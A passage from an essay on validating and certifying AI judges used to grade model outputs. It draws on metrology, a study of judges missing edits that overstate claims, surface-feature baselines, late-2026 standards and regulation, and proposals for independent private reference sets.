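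The specimen also leaves out the word "pass". Suppose the company wants a specificity of at least 75%. The judge scored 80%, but the interval extends down to 71%. The judge passes if only the measured value has to be at least 75%, but fails if the whole interval does. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that declares a pass has to state which rule it used.

### What agreement with reference cases cannot certify

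A photometer can agree perfectly with its reference and still measure the wrong thing. In near darkness, where V(λ) no longer describes human vision, a bluish lamp can look much brighter than a reddish one that gives the same dim reading. Recalibrating the photometer would not help, because the reference describes vision in brighter light.

A test has construct validity if it measures what people intend it to measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of a claim about a model's mathematical reasoning that rests only on how many maths problems it answered correctly. Construct validity matters for judges too. If the panel gave more weight to politeness than to correct refund terms, a judge that did the same would get excellent error rates. The Network also warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards qualities that a machine can easily score.

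In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice small changes that matter. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers made some edits that should not affect the verdict, such as changing the format or the order of clauses, and others that made the claim go too far. For example, a claim that a method may help in one river basin could become a claim about all basins, or lose the word "may".

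One AI model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then compared the sentences in each pair, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether one claimed too much. The researchers kept the edits whose intended effect was confirmed by a majority, 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant. Seven models from other families acted as judges and gave graded scores. The researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that every judge ignored at least 90% of the irrelevant edits.

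On average, the judges ignored 94.5% of irrelevant edits but responded to only 31.9% of relevant ones. They responded more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases (38.3%) than when it made the claim sound more certain (26.2%). They most often missed the removal of a cautious word such as "may", which changed 21% of verdicts, while merely reordering the clauses changed 8%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive judge, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 0.093. Yet Llama 4 Scout kept the same verdict after 97.9% of the irrelevant edits, so a test of steadiness alone would have ranked it joint first in the study, and would have ranked a judge that passed everything even higher.

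The figures probably understate what judges can do. All seven judges were small or fast models, and stronger ones might detect more. Some may have detected a change without moving their score across the cut-off. The study also covers only one kind of judgement, and its edits were deliberately small, so judges would not necessarily miss two thirds of the faults in everyday answers. But the gap between the two rates is large enough that a judge's consistency should not count as evidence that its verdicts are good.

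Agreement with human labels can also be less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers was labelled as better in public test sets, using features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four sets, the programs were right for 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. Norman and colleagues reported that Llama 3.3 70B had 84% agreement with experts on MT-Bench, which is about 17 points better than a program that uses only these surface features.

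Trying to remove such a clue can create a new one. RewardBench, another of the four sets, limits the length of the preferred answers so that a judge cannot succeed just by favouring long ones. As a result, the preferred answer is the shorter one in about 60% of pairs.

To cover these problems, the specimen certificate could also report how the judge responds to relevant and irrelevant edits, measured at the same cut-off, and how much agreement a program achieves from length and formatting alone. For the company's chatbots, a relevant edit might change "within 30 days" to "within 60 days" in an otherwise identical answer. These two entries would make it more credible that the judge grades the content, but people would still have to decide which content should pass.

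### Rules and standards in late 2026

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws and guidelines specifically requires an evaluator to recheck an AI judge against fixed cases. Most of the detailed advice on evaluation is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft.

In the United States, the main source of guidance is NIST. In January 2026 it released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated testing of language models. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST asked for comments on another draft in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), this draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, instead of relying on one test for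 everybody.

A third draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), followed on 24 November. It covers measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task, and is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.) NIST is also preparing a proposal for a formal standard on AI testing. The proposal was still an outline in August, and once finished it will go to a standards body, which will probably change it.

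The Network's guide deals more directly with judges. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as the first best-practice guide from the group, which has members from nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends validating a judge against human judgements on a representative sample and keeping logs of its grading. It mentions periodic human review but sets no interval for revalidating the judge. It also leaves open which recommendations an evaluator with little money should follow first.

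ISO and IEC have published several voluntary standards on AI. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into classes. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate concerns how the company manages AI, so a certified company could still use a poor evaluation tool. The standard requires the company to decide for itself what to measure, how and when.

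The older ISO/IEC 17025 is stricter about equipment, and it counts software as equipment. It requires a laboratory to monitor the validity of its results, for example by measuring reference materials or retesting items it has kept. If an accredited laboratory used an AI judge, regrading an anchor set would be an obvious way to meet this requirement. But accreditation is voluntary unless a law or a customer demands it.

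The EU's AI Act is binding, but the duty in Article 15(2) falls on the European Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with organisations such as metrology authorities. Other parts of the Act require providers of high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, declare it to users and document how often they test. Those provisions concern the AI system, so a provider could comply with their wording while using a judge that nobody had rechecked for years. For the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice requires signatories' evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

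The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that resembles the list of changes on the specimen certificate. The maker of an AI medical device can submit a plan that describes future changes, their risks and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The plan is optional, but a maker that uses one has to keep to it.

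Suppose a company has software that reads X-ray reports. It plans to retrain the software every year and release each new version only if it finds at least 90% of the serious cases. If an AI judge grades the yearly test and has become more lenient, a worse version could pass. Under the FDA's guidance on these plans, the maker should explain how it will obtain reliable reference grades and protect the test data, but the guidance does not specifically require rechecking an AI judge.

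A more general rule might require medical device makers to recheck an AI judge. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality requirements for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires makers to validate the software they use for measurement before first use and, "as appropriate", after changes. This seems to include a judge that helps decide whether a device meets its requirements. It is probably the closest thing to a binding duty to recheck a judge, though makers have some freedom to decide when a recheck is appropriate and do not have to use fixed reference cases.

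National metrology institutes have so far done more work on AI that analyses measurements than on AI judges. The UK's NPL has worked on European projects about AI for heart traces, mammograms, wearable sensors and pollen identification. It plans an on-demand service that would give customers evidence about particular aspects of an AI system. NPL acknowledges that metrology institutes have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies, and that the institutes' thoroughness makes it hard for them to keep up with AI.

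### Independent holders of private reference cases

An evaluator that chooses its own anchors can make its judge look good by choosing easy ones, even without meaning to. An independent body could instead hold a private set of anchors for each common kind of task. The evaluator would submit its judge and prompt, and the body would run them on the private set and return the error rates without revealing the answers or their grades. Two companies' certificates would be comparable because both judges would have graded the same cases.

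NIST began something similar for AI models in July 2026. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) uses unreleased test data, so developers cannot train on them. NIST (2026) describes the programme as a neutral third party. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. Participation is voluntary, and the programme does not test judges.

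Laboratories could also compare their results with one another, as national institutes do for the candela. For AI judges, an organiser could send the same 500 chatbot answers to several laboratories and ask each to report the share that is correct, with an uncertainty. Metrologists score such comparisons with a number called Eₙ:

Eₙ = (laboratory's result − reference result) ÷ √(U² + U_ref²)

U is the laboratory's expanded uncertainty and U_ref that of the reference result. A laboratory passes if Eₙ lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a large panel of experts sets the reference at 70%, give or take 4 points:

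| Laboratory | Result | Stated uncertainty | Eₙ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 8 points | −0.89 | Pass |
| B | 64% | 2 points | −1.34 | Fail |

Laboratory B came closer to the reference but failed because it claimed too much precision. This kind of test is useful for AI evaluation, where some evaluators still publish scores without stating their uncertainty.

Comparing laboratories would be easier in one respect than it is in optics, where a shared filter can change as it travels between them. Stored answers stay the same, and every laboratory can receive them on the same day.

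Cost is a serious objection. If three experts each spend five minutes on each of 200 answers, one anchor set takes 50 hours. Three hundred sets would take 15,000 hours, or $1.5 million at $100 an hour, and the holder would have to renew them as cases leaked or went out of date. The US government's centre for testing AI, until recently called CAISI, has about $10 million a year for all its work, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It would be more realistic to start with a few common tasks, such as summarising medical notes.

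Private cases can also leak. A holder that tests a judge on its provider's computers has to trust the provider's promise not to keep the cases. Running the judge on the holder's own computers avoids this, but requires the developer to hand over its model.

Even if nobody sees the cases, an evaluator can exploit the scores by submitting many versions of a prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 85% and make independent mistakes. On 200 cases, the highest-scoring version would get about 90% by luck. The holder of the cases could limit the number of submissions or keep a second set for a final test.

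A certificate may also give people too much confidence. Corporate Compliance Insights, discussing NIST's August draft, warns that a passing score "can create the wrong kind of confidence" and argues that organisations should first ask whether they learned what they needed to know from the evaluation. PYMNTS reports that NIST has cautioned that early AITE results may not predict performance in other uses, and that publishing them does not amount to government approval. Comparisons between laboratories can also mislead, because laboratories that all use the same judge will agree closely even when it is wrong.

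Whoever holds the reference cases also has to stay independent. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two unnamed former officials said that its officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political pressure could alter or suppress its findings, while others argue that closer ties to the president could bring it more money. Spreading the reference cases among several institutes in different countries would make it easier to notice if one of them changed its standards.

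The last objection is that it may be too soon for standards. If regulators fixed the anchor sets and acceptable error rates now, evaluators might have to keep using them long after they stopped being suitable. The standard for light meters, for example, still requires a filament lamp, although most new lighting uses LEDs. It would be less risky to standardize only what a certificate must report. Every certificate could be required to give the judge's version, the source of the grades and the error rates, and each user could decide which error rates are acceptable.
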